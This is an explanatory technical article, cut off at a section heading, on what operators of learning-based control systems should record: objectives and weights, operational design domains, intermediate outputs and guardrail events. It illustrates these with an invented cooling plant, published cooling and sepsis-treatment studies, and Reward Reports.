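# What operators should record about learning-based control systems: objectives, operating conditions, intermediate outputs and guardrail violations

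## What is a learning-based control system, and what does its operator need to know about it?

A learning-based control system controls a physical process and uses a model trained on data to make at least some of its decisions. Such systems fly drones, steer cars, move robot arms and run the chillers that cool large buildings. The field draws on control theory and reinforcement learning. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) compares the two traditions. Control theory starts from a mathematical model of the machine and derives guarantees for known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, adapts readily to new situations but traditionally lacks such guarantees.

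Cooling plants are a good first example because their goal is simple and they change slowly. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, which staff then applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that controlled the equipment directly, with average energy savings of around 30 percent against earlier performance. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method applied at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, where it used about 9 and 13 percent less energy than the rule-based controllers of Trane, a supplier of building management systems.

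Evidence from working plants is still thin and, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), has not kept pace with the algorithms. Outsiders cannot always tell what kind of system a plant uses. Luo and colleagues call their reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning until a public primary source establishes it. The definition above covers the Google system whether or not it uses reinforcement learning, because trained networks predicted the effect of each action.

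Here, "the operator" means the organisation that runs such a system and is accountable for it, and "the operator on shift" means the person at the console.

### The control loop

The worked examples all use one invented plant. Its controller sets the cooling of a server hall every five minutes, 288 times a day, with the aim of saving electricity. The air entering the servers (the inlet air) must not exceed 27 °C. The design covers outdoor temperatures from −5 to 35 °C and computing loads from 2 to 8 MW. Each five-minute cycle runs as follows.

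1. Sensors measure the process and its surroundings: inlet air, outdoor air, computing load, and the state of every pump, fan and chiller.
2. Software turns the readings into a state estimate, a current picture of the process. This already involves choices. Luo and colleagues kept 50 of the 176 measurements available to them, and their software could bridge a short gap in a sensor's readings with an earlier value.
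3. The policy, which is the learned rule that turns what the system observes into an action, proposes something to do, such as letting the chilled water run half a degree warmer.
4. The guardrail, a check outside the policy that can limit, replace or block its actions, compares the proposal with its own limits. In Google's data centres the local control system made this check on site, after the cloud software had applied its own constraints.
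5. Actuators (valves, motors, compressors) carry out the resulting command.
6. The process responds to the command and to everything else that is happening to it, such as a hot afternoon or a burst of computing. The sensors then take the next readings.

In compact form:

- proposed action = policy(state estimate)
- command = guardrail(state estimate, proposed action)
- next state = process(state, command, disturbance)

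Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that in a closed loop, each action changes both the environment and the observations available for the next decision. A poor command at 14:05, for example, affects the input at 14:10, so nobody can judge the later decision without knowing the earlier one.

The optimisation objective is the quantity the system is trained or programmed to raise or lower, with its weights and constraints. In the invented plant, it is electricity use, subject to the temperature limit. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers meant the system to work, stated as parameters, ranges and allowed combinations. Leaving the ODD and breaking a temperature limit are separate events. On a 37 °C day, for example, the invented plant is outside its ODD even if the inlet air stays within the limit at 24 °C.

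An intermediate output is a result that the software produces between sensor input and final command, such as a detected object, a forecast or a rejected plan. A system can produce a great many of these. At each step, Luo and colleagues' system generated up to 100,000 candidate actions. For each candidate, it predicted energy use and 24 constrained quantities. It discarded the candidates likely to break a constraint and chose among the rest by predicted energy use and the uncertainty of that prediction. Telemetry consists of measurements that a running system sends out about its own state, such as pump speeds or the time the model took to compute an answer.

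A hard limit is a value that the controlled process must not cross, here 27 °C. The simulated data-centre study in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) uses the same upper bound for indoor air. The guardrail zone is the band of states next to a hard limit in which the guardrail begins to act, here from 26 °C upwards. A guardrail intervention occurs when the guardrail changes or blocks the action the policy proposed, so that the command differs from the proposed action. A guardrail violation occurs when the process crosses a limit that the guardrail enforces, whether or not harm follows.

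Violations can occur even when a guardrail works perfectly. Luo and colleagues' system had 59 constraints on actions, which software can guarantee by never issuing a forbidden command. The other 24 constraints applied to future sensor readings, which the system could only predict. The invented plant's 27 °C limit also applies to a future reading, so a sudden jump in computing load can push the air temperature above it before the next decision is due.

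### What changes when the policy is learned

In a conventional chiller plant, engineers program a "sequence of operations", the rules that determine when each piece of equipment starts and which target values it receives. If a second chiller starts unexpectedly, someone can open the program and find the condition that triggered it.

For a learned policy, engineers choose the data and write a training procedure instead of writing the control rule themselves. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs score well. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies in several countries, describes machine learning as making decisions "without being explicitly programmed". It warns that the resulting opacity makes errors hard to diagnose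 and systems hard to audit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described a "paradigm shift from programming to learning" in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, and said that existing software assurance methods do not cover this shift. The paper deferred reinforcement learning, which EASA (2026) has since added in a draft of the next issue.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, cite the slogan "data is the new specification". They add that for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, someone has to translate the safety and performance requirement into reward signals, and the translation can go wrong. Inspecting the network's internals helps little, because a single neuron has no clear meaning, unlike a named variable in a program.

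For example, the model in Luo and colleagues' system had to predict how much energy each possible action would use, but early on it learned to ignore the actions almost entirely and predict from the weather, the load and other state readings. The old rule-based controller had made many of the same choices throughout, so the training data contained little information about the effects of other choices. The usual measure of prediction error looked fine, and the team found the fault only by changing one action at a time and checking whether the prediction changed. Reading the code would not have revealed the fault, because the code correctly implemented what its programmers had specified.

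The rule also changes over time. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far, so the same readings could lead to different actions from one day to the next. Sensors drifted, and one recalibration made the readings jump. The software that passed commands to the equipment also changed several times during the trial.

Code still explains part of what such a system does. In Luo and colleagues' buildings, a hand-written heuristic decided how many chillers to run, and reading the program shows how it made that decision. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined how much code reading can explain in a mixed system from a neighbouring field, the software that selects posts for users of the social network X. Working backwards through about 615,000 lines of published code, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the running system depended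 on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release. The published code also includes a default factor of 0.75 for scaling down posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, but the live system may override it. The operator of a cooling plant has access to its own weights and settings, so the count of 13 does not carry over. But its system also depends on more than code, and if the operator keeps the code and overwrites last month's weights and settings, it can no longer fully explain last month's decisions, just as outside auditors cannot fully explain X's.

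### The design record and the runtime log

A design record and a runtime log can together fill the gap. The design record is a versioned account of objectives, assumptions and design choices that the developers write during development and update with each change. The runtime log is a time-stamped record that the system automatically makes of what happens while it operates.

Suppose that at 14:05 the outdoor air is at 31 °C, the hall draws 6.5 MW and the inlet air is at 25.6 °C. The policy proposes warmer chilled water, the guardrail allows it, and by 14:20 the inlet air has reached 26.2 °C, inside the guardrail zone. The runtime log contains all of this, but an operator can't tell from it whether anything went wrong. The designers may have wanted the hall to run warm to save electricity, and accepted short visits to the zone. Or they may have included a penalty to keep the air below 26 °C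 and set it too low. The objective needs repair only in the second case, and the operator needs the design record to tell which case applies.

The design record is not enough on its own either. It contains the intended ranges and weights, but does not show that an inlet sensor read half a degree low that day or that the air reached 26.2 °C.

Luo and colleagues ran into this problem. At some steps their system produced no action. The runtime data showed that this had happened, but the stored configuration of objectives and constraints was needed to explain it. No candidate action satisfied all the constraints because several contradicted one another. The team then had to ask Trane's engineers which constraints the plant really required, and a design record should already contain that kind of reasoning. At other times both the learned controller and the old rule-based one violated the stated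 limits because people had set them too tight, so a count of violations alone would have wrongly suggested that both controllers were unsafe.

Logs can also record a result without its cause. Gao and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, but the log would show the same event in each case. CISA's example of an audit trail, for a system that predicts maintenance needs, lists timestamps, inputs and outputs. Operators need these records, but they would not show which of the three problems caused the gripper to miss the cup.

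*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with a different kind of AI, uses "traceability" to mean the ability to connect an outcome to the configurations, data and decisions that produced it, and to the people responsible. For a control system, this means at least that every log entry identifies the version of the model and settings in use at the time, and that the design record has an entry for that version.

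### Who reads the records

EASA names engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators among the people who need insight into how such a system works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone can override a single output. In the systemic layer, developers look for problems across many decisions. In the compliance layer, officers enforce rules and contracts. Combining the two accounts gives four readers for the invented plant. These are roles, so one engineer in a small company may fill two of them.

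The operator on shift needs to know whether the system is within its limits now or whether she should take over. At 14:20 she needs to see the inlet temperature, whether it is rising or falling, and any action by the guardrail, in a form she can take in within seconds. A complete log doesn't help her if it is on a server she cannot see. Google's operators could leave AI control at any time and fall back on the on-site rules, but that option is of little use to an operator who notices a problem late. CISA cautions that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Gaube and colleagues add that monitoring suffers when the relevant signals are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems.

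The developer wants to know whether the system still behaves as designed and, if not, which part to change. A developer can learn little from one visit to the guardrail zone, but a rising number of visits over a month may point to a drifting sensor or a model that no longer fits the plant. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their system's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times they found the rule-based controller taking useful actions that their own constraints forbade, so they relaxed the constraints.

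A safety investigator needs to establish what happened in an incident, in what order, and why. Investigators depend more than the other readers on what people chose to record beforehand, because no one can go back and take a measurement that the system did not store. A regulator looks at a longer period and asks whether the operator kept the system within the conditions and limits it declared, and whether it can demonstrate this. EASA similarly divides recording into three purposes: safe day-to-day use, the designer's continuing safety assessment, and accident investigation.

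All four readers draw on the same four kinds of information, in different amounts and at different speeds.

| Kind of information | Question it answers | In the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and rationale | What was the system meant to achieve, and why did its designers build it this way? | Save electricity; reasons for the 26 °C threshold |
| Operating conditions | Was the system working in the conditions it was built for? | Outdoor temperature and computing load against the ODD |
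| Intermediate outputs | How did the system get from its measurements to this command? | Forecast inlet temperature; rejected settings |
| Guardrail events | Did the process approach or cross a limit, and what did the guardrail do? | Entry into the zone at 14:20; any changed or blocked command |

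## What should be recorded about the goal the system optimises and the reasons for its design?

In the invented plant, the inlet air reached 26.2 °C at 14:20, and only the design record could show whether anyone had meant that to happen. Suppose that the plant's software forecasts the result of each possible setting and picks the one with the lowest cost:

cost = energy + λ × max(0, T − 26)²

T is the forecast inlet temperature in °C. The expression max(0, T − 26) is the number of degrees above 26, or zero if the air is cooler than that. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much electricity the designers are willing to use to avoid warm air. At one decision, the software has two options.

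| Option | Energy | Forecast inlet air | Cost with λ = 10 | Cost with λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 units | 25.8 °C | 100 | 100 |
| B | 92 units | 26.6 °C | 92 + 3.6 = 95.6 | 92 + 18 = 110 |

With λ = 10 the system picks B, and with λ = 50 it picks A. The choice changes at λ = 8 / 0.36, or about 22, where the penalty on B equals the 8 units that B saves. Two plants with identical sensors, forecasts and code could therefore act differently, and an investigator could not tell why from a log of their actions. If the log also contained the forecasts for both options, she could work out that λ was below about 22 when the system chose B, but not whether it was 10 or 20, or whether someone had chosen the value deliberately or forgotten to change the default.

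The record should also give the unit of λ, so the full entry is 10 units of electricity per °C². If an engineer switches the temperature feed to Fahrenheit and converts the threshold but leaves λ at 10, option B is 1.08 °F too warm instead of 0.6 °C. Its cost rises to about 103.7 and the system switches to A, although the settings file still contains "λ = 10".

A penalty alone cannot guarantee that the system stays within the 27 °C limit. Even with λ = 50, the penalty at 26.2 °C is only 2 units, so the system will enter the guardrail zone whenever doing so saves more than that. At 27.1 °C the penalty is 60.5 units, which a large enough saving could still outweigh. The limit therefore has to be a constraint, which rules out any option that exceeds it, whatever the saving. Operators should record the constraint separately from the penalty.

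### The fields of a design record

The entries in the right-hand column are invented, like the plant.

| Field | Why a reader needs it | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Objective function, weights and units | To recompute why the system preferred one action to another | The cost formula above; λ = 10 units per °C² |
| Constraints | To separate what the system may trade away from what it may not | Forecast inlet air no higher than 27 °C |
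| Training data and simulator versions | To know which situations the model has learned from | Plant data from two winters and one summer; simulator 3.2 |
| Assumptions | To notice when the design no longer fits the plant | Computing load changes by less than 1 MW in five minutes |
| Rejected alternatives | To avoid repeating old work, and to see what the designers knew | λ = 50: cooler hall, but too little saving in simulation |
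| Reasons for the architecture | To judge whether a learned part is still the right choice | Learned forecasts, because chiller efficiency shifts with weather and age |
| Known failure modes | To know what to watch for | Forecast runs low for ten minutes after a sudden rise in load |
| Date, author and reason for each change | To find the person who can explain a decision | 3 March: λ cut from 50 to 10 to save electricity; engineer and approver named |

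An assumption is most useful when someone can check it. An engineer can compare "the load changes by less than 1 MW in five minutes" with the runtime log every night, but "the load is fairly stable" is too vague to test.

Operators should record the simulator version with the objective because the same formula can have different effects in different training environments. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the Reward Reports proposal discussed below, writes in Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* that modifying the environment changes the information that reaches the learning system, and therefore what the reward function means. If the plant's simulator underestimates how fast the hall warms, a controller trained with λ = 50 may run the real hall as warm as one trained with a lower weight.

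Operators should record why and when they rejected an alternative, because the reason can stop applying. For example, a team may turn down a larger model because it takes six minutes to compute an answer and the plant needs one every five. Two years later, faster hardware removes that objection, but only readers who know the reason will realise this.

Recording the author's name lets the team know whom to ask when a constraint looks doubtful, as several did to Luo and colleagues. It also supports accountability. Ryan, Porter and colleagues observe in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* that regulation increasingly requires safety engineers to provide evidence of responsible use of AI. Annex IV of the EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to record part of this information, including design choices and their rationale.

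### Reward Reports

The Reward Report is the main proposal for documenting reinforcement learning systems in this way. The white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) introduced it, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a six-section template with examples.

1. System details: who runs the system, whom to contact, and the dates between which this reward function applies.
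2. Optimisation intent: the goal in ordinary words, why the designers chose learning over a hand-designed rule, what the reward includes, and known failures. This section also covers "oversight metrics", which people watch but leave out of the reward.
3. Institutional interface: whose job the system takes over, whom else it affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
4. Implementation: how the designers built and scaled the reward, how they measure its parts, which algorithm they use, and how data reaches it.
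5. Evaluation: how they tested the system and how far the results carry over to real operation.
6. System maintenance: how often people will review the report, which events trigger an earlier review, and a changelog.

Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference from other machine learning documentation, because a deployed system keeps changing even when nobody edits its goal. They distinguish three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, the system reacts to what it observes. In behaviour feedback, new data changes the policy itself. In exogenous feedback, the world around the system changes in response to it in ways its designers did not model.

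In their hypothetical traffic example, a learned controller sends speed advice to self-driving cars near a motorway exit in California to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The reward is highest when average traffic speed equals 25 metres per second, and it falls by 0.1 for every second by which a controlled car's gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than one second. Because the report gives these numbers, a reader can work out how the reward weighs speed against distance: a car following half a second too closely lowers the reward by 0.05, the same as average speed being off by 0.05 metres per second. A traffic engineer might well question that weighting, but could not do so from a statement that the system "balances speed and safe distance".

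The changelog then records eight months of events. The deployed controller earns less reward than in simulation, so the team lengthens the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres. Officials notice that the controller slows diesel vehicles, and they add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics without changing the reward. Two months later, residents of a nearby city complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials reread the changelog, connect the complaints with the earlier observation and set up a task force. This is exogenous feedback, which no measure in the reward would have revealed.

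The example is fictional, so it shows how the authors intend a Reward Report to work but is not evidence that one does. It also contains the kind of mistake that real records will have. The section on failure modes dates the diesel problem to version 0.3, but the changelog dates it to version 0.4.

A second example is MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. It ranks films by a weighted sum of the user's predicted rating (0.9) and recent popularity (0.1). Before version 4.0, in November 2014, it used the predicted rating alone. The report mentions this in its section on performance metrics, but the changelog entry for version 4.0 omits the change of objective while listing the new interface, a choice of recommendation models and other changes. An operator can guard against such omissions by having software compare the objective's settings between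 releases and refuse any release whose changelog does not account for a difference.

The remaining examples, on DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, both have gaps. The MuZero report has nothing under limitations and "Not documented" under engineering tricks. The BlenderBot report leaves blank the field on how the reward is measured and gives no timetable for retraining, even though Gilbert and colleagues corresponded with the chatbot's designers. A plant operator could fill in such fields because it has information that outsiders lack. But none of the four examples is an operator's report on its own physical plant, so they give little indication of how much work such a report would take.

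Much of the visible follow-up to Reward Reports came from the team that proposed them. Lambert wrote a unit on them for an online course, Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*. The unit invites readers to help write reports on well-known systems because, it argues, companies are largely unregulated and the burden of documentation falls on the public. The team also planned a workshop for participants to try out and criticise Reward Reports. The project's website acknowledges that many questions remain about how the framework applies to different uses of reinforcement learning. By comparison, *AI Cards* (2024), a rival proposal modelled on the EU AI Act, lists datasheets, model cards and factsheets among widely adopted formats.

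*Evaluation Cards* (2026) criticises existing formats for documenting AI evaluations because people must fill in the fields by hand, repeating work they have already done elsewhere, and this hinders adoption. Reward Reports have the same weakness. In the invented plant, software can copy λ, the constraints, the data version and the date into the record at each release, so people need to write only the rest, chiefly the assumptions and reasons.

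For a control system, the template also needs a separate field for hard constraints and a way to link each logged decision to a version of the report.

Model cards, the better-known format, describe a trained model's intended uses, training and measured performance. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) notes that they include performance metrics without a structured account of the evaluation method or the assumptions behind it. Gilbert and colleagues write that model cards also leave out why the designers chose a learning method and what evidence would show that the choice was wrong.

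A model card would leave out even more about the invented plant, because the trained model forecasts temperature and energy and does not include λ. The card would be identical whether the plant picked option A or option B. The operator should still keep one, because readers need to know how accurate the forecasts are, but it cannot replace the account of the objective.

### The sepsis study

In one well-documented medical case, researchers changed an objective for safety and published the results. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors treat its severe form with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A common vasopressor has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change in dose acts fast. A sharp drop in the dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

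*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) adapts a system from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) that learns from hospital records and recommends doses. The system chooses among five vasopressor levels, from zero to a top level with a median of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Its reward is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if not, with smaller amounts for changes in organ failure and blood lactate.

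The team explained why its design differed from the earlier one. It counted deaths within 90 days instead of deaths in hospital, because some patients who are unlikely to survive go home. It dropped the length of treatment from the inputs, since doctors would not stop treating someone just because treatment had been long. Each reason takes one sentence and lets a later engineer judge whether they agree with the choice.

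The researchers then counted the patients for whom the recommended dose jumped between zero and the top level in a single step. The first policy made such jumps far more often than doctors had. In response, the researchers added an input for the change from the previous dose, which the first policy had not received. They also added a penalty to the training cost function that applied when the dose changed by more than 0.75.

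| Measure (2,160 test patients) | Doctors | First policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the largest dose jump | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The most dangerous policy had the highest estimated reward because the reward did not penalise dose jumps. Anyone relying on a record of only the reward function and the score would have chosen the wrong version. They would also have missed the redesign, which changed the inputs and the training loss but not the reward. For a reinforcement learning system, the objective in the design record therefore has to include the reward and every extra term that training minimises.

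These results come from historical records, since the team could not test on patients, and the reward figures depend on a model that the team fitted to the same kind of data. The study also omits details needed to understand the modified policy. Jia and colleagues made both changes together and give no result for either alone. They print the new cost function with two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, but no values for them. Taken literally, the formula makes the penalty depend on which dose level scores highest. A small adjustment to the network usually doesn't change which level that is, so the penalty stays the same, and the formula alone doesn't show how the penalty affected training. A reader would have to check the team's published code to find out. An operator's record should likewise link the formula to the exact code.

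Recording a known failure mode can spare later teams from rediscovering it. For example, *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated benchmark for testing algorithms, cites the study in its limitations section and cautions that policies based only on the patient's current state may change doses abruptly.

The same group then built a safety case for the system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), a team of safety engineers, machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant listed 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change, from a kinked line to a badly chosen cost function. They turned the causes in the model's design into requirements and linked each requirement to a design choice, so a reader can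 trace the steps from hazard to design. For example, an unsuitable cost function could cause dose jumps, so the team required the cost function to penalise them. The team added the penalty, and the number of affected patients then fell from 756 to 170.

A Reward Report has no such chain. Its author can explain why λ is 10 without arguing that 10 is safe enough, whereas a safety case has to make that argument and expose it to challenge. In the sepsis case, the main requirement was that sudden dose changes be "close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues judged that the modified policy met it, with sudden changes affecting 8 percent of patients, compared with 3 percent under doctors' own decisions. Another reviewer could reasonably object that the rate was more than double. There would be less room for disagreement if the team had put a number in the requirement before the test.

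A safety case takes a good deal of specialist work, and its authors have to revise it as the system and its surroundings change. Jia and colleagues say this should continue during operation. The changelog of a Reward Report is a natural place to find changes that may require a revision. For example, if someone cuts λ from 50 to 10, every argument that relied on the value of 50 needs to be reviewed.

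### Linking each log entry to the exact version

Even a good design record is of little use to investigators if they cannot tell which version applied at the time of the incident. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *4.4 Provision for investigation of incidents and accidents* states that investigators of autonomous systems often need both the data from before the accident and the ability to interpret it, but its entry for practical guidance reads "To be determined".

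One workable method is to have software write a release list each time the operator puts a new combination of components into service. The list covers everything that can affect a decision: the model's weights, the objective and its λ, the constraints, the code that prepares sensor readings, the calibration tables and the guardrail's settings. Beside each item, the software stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Every runtime entry includes the list's unique identifier. An investigator who finds "release 41" in the 14:05 entry can open that list, read λ = 10, and go from there to the changelog entry of 3 March and the engineer who wrote it.

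A label such as "latest" does not reliably identify a version, because it refers to a different one after the next update. The running software should compute the fingerprints from the files it has loaded, since an update can fail and leave the old version in service while the deployment plan lists the new one. It should also store the values in effect after any override, which the auditors of X could not see.

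Developers already have tools that record part of this information. In the *reports gallery* documentation from Weights & Biases, which sells experiment-tracking software, the training runs in a report link to their parameters, metrics, logs and code. The operator also has to link the training run to the plant.

It also matters whether a system uses its objective while running or only during training. The invented plant's software computes the cost at every decision, so a new λ takes effect within five minutes. A system like the one for sepsis uses the objective only to train the network, so editing λ in the settings file changes nothing until someone retrains the network. The log entry must then lead to the λ used to train the weights that produced the logged decision, which may differ from the λ in the current file.

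If the system learns while deployed, each version may be used only briefly. With daily retraining, as in Luo and colleagues' trial, the invented plant would get a new version every 288 decisions, and the operator could save each one. Some systems update after every decision. The operator must then save the model each time or save enough to rebuild it: a recent full copy, all training data since that copy in its original order, the update code and the random seeds. The operator should occasionally test the rebuilding, because small rounding differences between computers can add up to a different model.

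For each update to a learning system, operators should also record the training data, the tests the new version had to pass, the person or rule that approved it, and the condition for returning the plant to the previous version. They should label the training data with the controller that was running the plant at the time, because a system that learns from its own choices gets little data on what other choices would have led to. The MovieLens report describes the same problem in film ratings, where users rate only films that have appeared on a page and that they have watched, and the site influences both.

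### Stated and learned objectives

A critic could object that these records document the wrong thing, because training does not guarantee that the policy pursues the objective its designers wrote down. The sepsis study supports this objection, since 170 patients still had the largest dose jump after the team had added a penalty against it. So does Luo and colleagues' early model, which largely ignored its own actions.

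The objection is weaker where software computes the stated cost at each decision, as in the invented plant. There, λ does determine the choice between A and B, but the forecast can be wrong. The objection applies fully to policies that come directly from training, where the formula describes only the objective used to train the network.

Even there, the stated objective is useful because people can measure the policy against it. Jia and colleagues could call the remaining 170 cases a shortfall only because they had written down what they wanted. Each stated aim therefore needs a test of behaviour and its result recorded next to it. If a record gave the penalty without a count of the remaining cases, most readers would assume that the jumps had gone.

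For a plant with a directly trained policy, the operator could keep a fixed set of past situations and run every new version of the policy on it. The operator would then use the recorded formula to calculate how much worse each choice is than the best available one. With λ = 50, for example, choosing option B when A is available is 10 units worse. If the average gap grows from one version to the next, the policy is moving away from its stated objective, regardless of its training score.

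A test has to measure what the design is meant to achieve. Jia and colleagues also examined which patient data best predicted their modified policy's recommendations, and found that the strongest predictors were sensible medical factors such as organ failure. But that analysis covered only whether the policy recommended a vasopressor, not how much, so it could not have revealed a jump in dose.

A test can also miss behaviour close to what it counts. The sepsis penalty began at a dose change of 0.75, and the headline count covered only jumps between zero and the top level. A move from the lowest non-zero level, with a median of 0.04, to the top level is a change of 0.746, so it was neither penalised nor counted, though it is almost as abrupt. Readers can find this gap only because Jia and colleagues reported both the threshold and the dose levels. The study's plots suggest that doses became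 smoother overall, so the modified policy may not have exploited the gap. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) later combined constraints during training with a separate safety filter that runs alongside the trained system.

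## How can a record show whether the system was working in the conditions it was built for?

A design record can give the reason λ is 10, but that reason applies only to the conditions the designers had in mind. If the hall draws 9 MW on a 37 °C afternoon, there is little evidence to support the forecasts or the weight, and anyone judging the system's decisions needs to know that first.

### From road vehicles to aircraft

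The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the definition for road vehicles, which names limits on environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. An ODD was originally a fixed description of where developers could deploy a vehicle. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), recent research also uses ODDs while the vehicle is running, so that it can scale back before it reaches a limit.

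Aviation already had a similar idea in the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to learned functions. It sorts ODD parameters into environmental ones, such as air temperature, operational ones, such as altitude, and system health ones, such as a failed sensor. The invented plant's ODD has no health parameter, so the plant still counts as inside its ODD when a chiller is broken.

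Carmakers use "ODD" for the conditions the whole system is designed for. EASA calls those conditions the operational domain and keeps "ODD" for the learned component, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, a take-off function has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level up to 15,000 feet, but there is too little data from below sea level to train on, so the model's ODD starts at sea level. The invented plant would have the same kind of gap if its two winters of data contained few freezing nights. Its log should therefore state whether "inside the ODD" refers to the plant or to the forecasting model.

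At either level, an ODD has two parts, which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the taxonomy and the ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges. The ontology describes how the parameters constrain one another, as when a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. Engineers can often write down the ranges easily, but the relations are much harder to specify, especially where they depend on something as complex as the weather.

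### What to log

For each decision, the runtime log needs to contain enough information for a reader to repeat the membership test. An entry from the invented plant might look like this.

| Field | Entry at 15:40 |
|---|---|
| Parameter values, with the time of each reading | 34.0 °C at 15:39:50; 7.8 MW at 15:39:55 |
| ODD version | Version 6, part of release 41 |
| Membership result for each test | Ranges: inside. Combination: outside |
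| Parameters with no valid measurement | None |
| Start of the current period outside | 15:25 |

The ODD version matters because ranges change, and because the ODD and the training data can come to differ without anyone noticing. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against the ODD for a camera-based landing system. They found that only about 64 percent of the images were inside it, and removed the rest before training.

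The membership result needs a third value, "unknown". If the load meter fails, the plant may be inside or outside its ODD, and a default of "inside" would hide the failure. Software that fills the gap with an earlier reading would also hide it, so the log should mark such values. Some parameters have no sensor. Werner and colleagues give the example of weather that a camera image captures only indirectly. They propose adding a column to the ODD table that names the sensor behind each parameter. An operator who sees an empty cell in that column then knows that the log will never contain a direct check of that parameter.

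A system can misjudge whether it is inside its ODD because it misreads the conditions or because it wrongly compares them with the permitted ones. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) separates these steps in a safety argument for automated trucks. One claim is that the truck classifies the value of each ODD parameter correctly, and another is that it recognises an ODD exit by comparing those values with the permitted conditions. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes vehicles that drove past ramp-closure signs. In a case like this, a log that recorded only "inside" or "outside" would not show an investigator whether a car had failed to detect the sign, had detected it and still treated the ramp as open, or had an ODD that never excluded such zones.

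A sharp boundary can produce many entry and exit times when conditions stay close to it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD ends at a network delay of 250 milliseconds. If the delay hovers around that value, the vehicle may switch in and out many times, possibly without detecting it. At the invented plant, outdoor readings of 34.9, 35.1, 34.9 and 35.1 °C would produce two exits in twenty minutes. The log can avoid this as a thermostat does, by using two thresholds, so that an exit starts above 35 °C and ends only below 34.5 °C. The operator should also keep the result of each reading, because someone may later question the grouping rule.

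### Why range checks miss unusual combinations

An outdoor temperature of 34 °C and a load of 7.8 MW are each within the plant's range. But the training data covers only one summer, and the hottest days may have fallen in a holiday week when the hall was half idle. In that case, the forecasting model was never trained on a hot day with a nearly full hall, which is when the chillers have the least spare capacity.

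A table of ranges cannot exclude a combination of values that are each allowed separately. In the format that Werner and colleagues adapt from a road-vehicle standard, a value marked "included" is permitted in every combination with the other included values. Kaakai and colleagues give an example from the take-off envelope, where Mach 0 and 15,000 feet are each allowed but cannot occur together because there are no runways at that altitude. Allowing that pair does little harm because no aircraft will take off there, but the plant's hot, busy afternoon is more dangerous because it can happen.

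An operator also cannot wait until the data covers every combination. Ten parameters, each divided into five bands, give about 9.8 million combinations. At 288 decisions a day, covering each one once would take about 93 years.

### The kernel method

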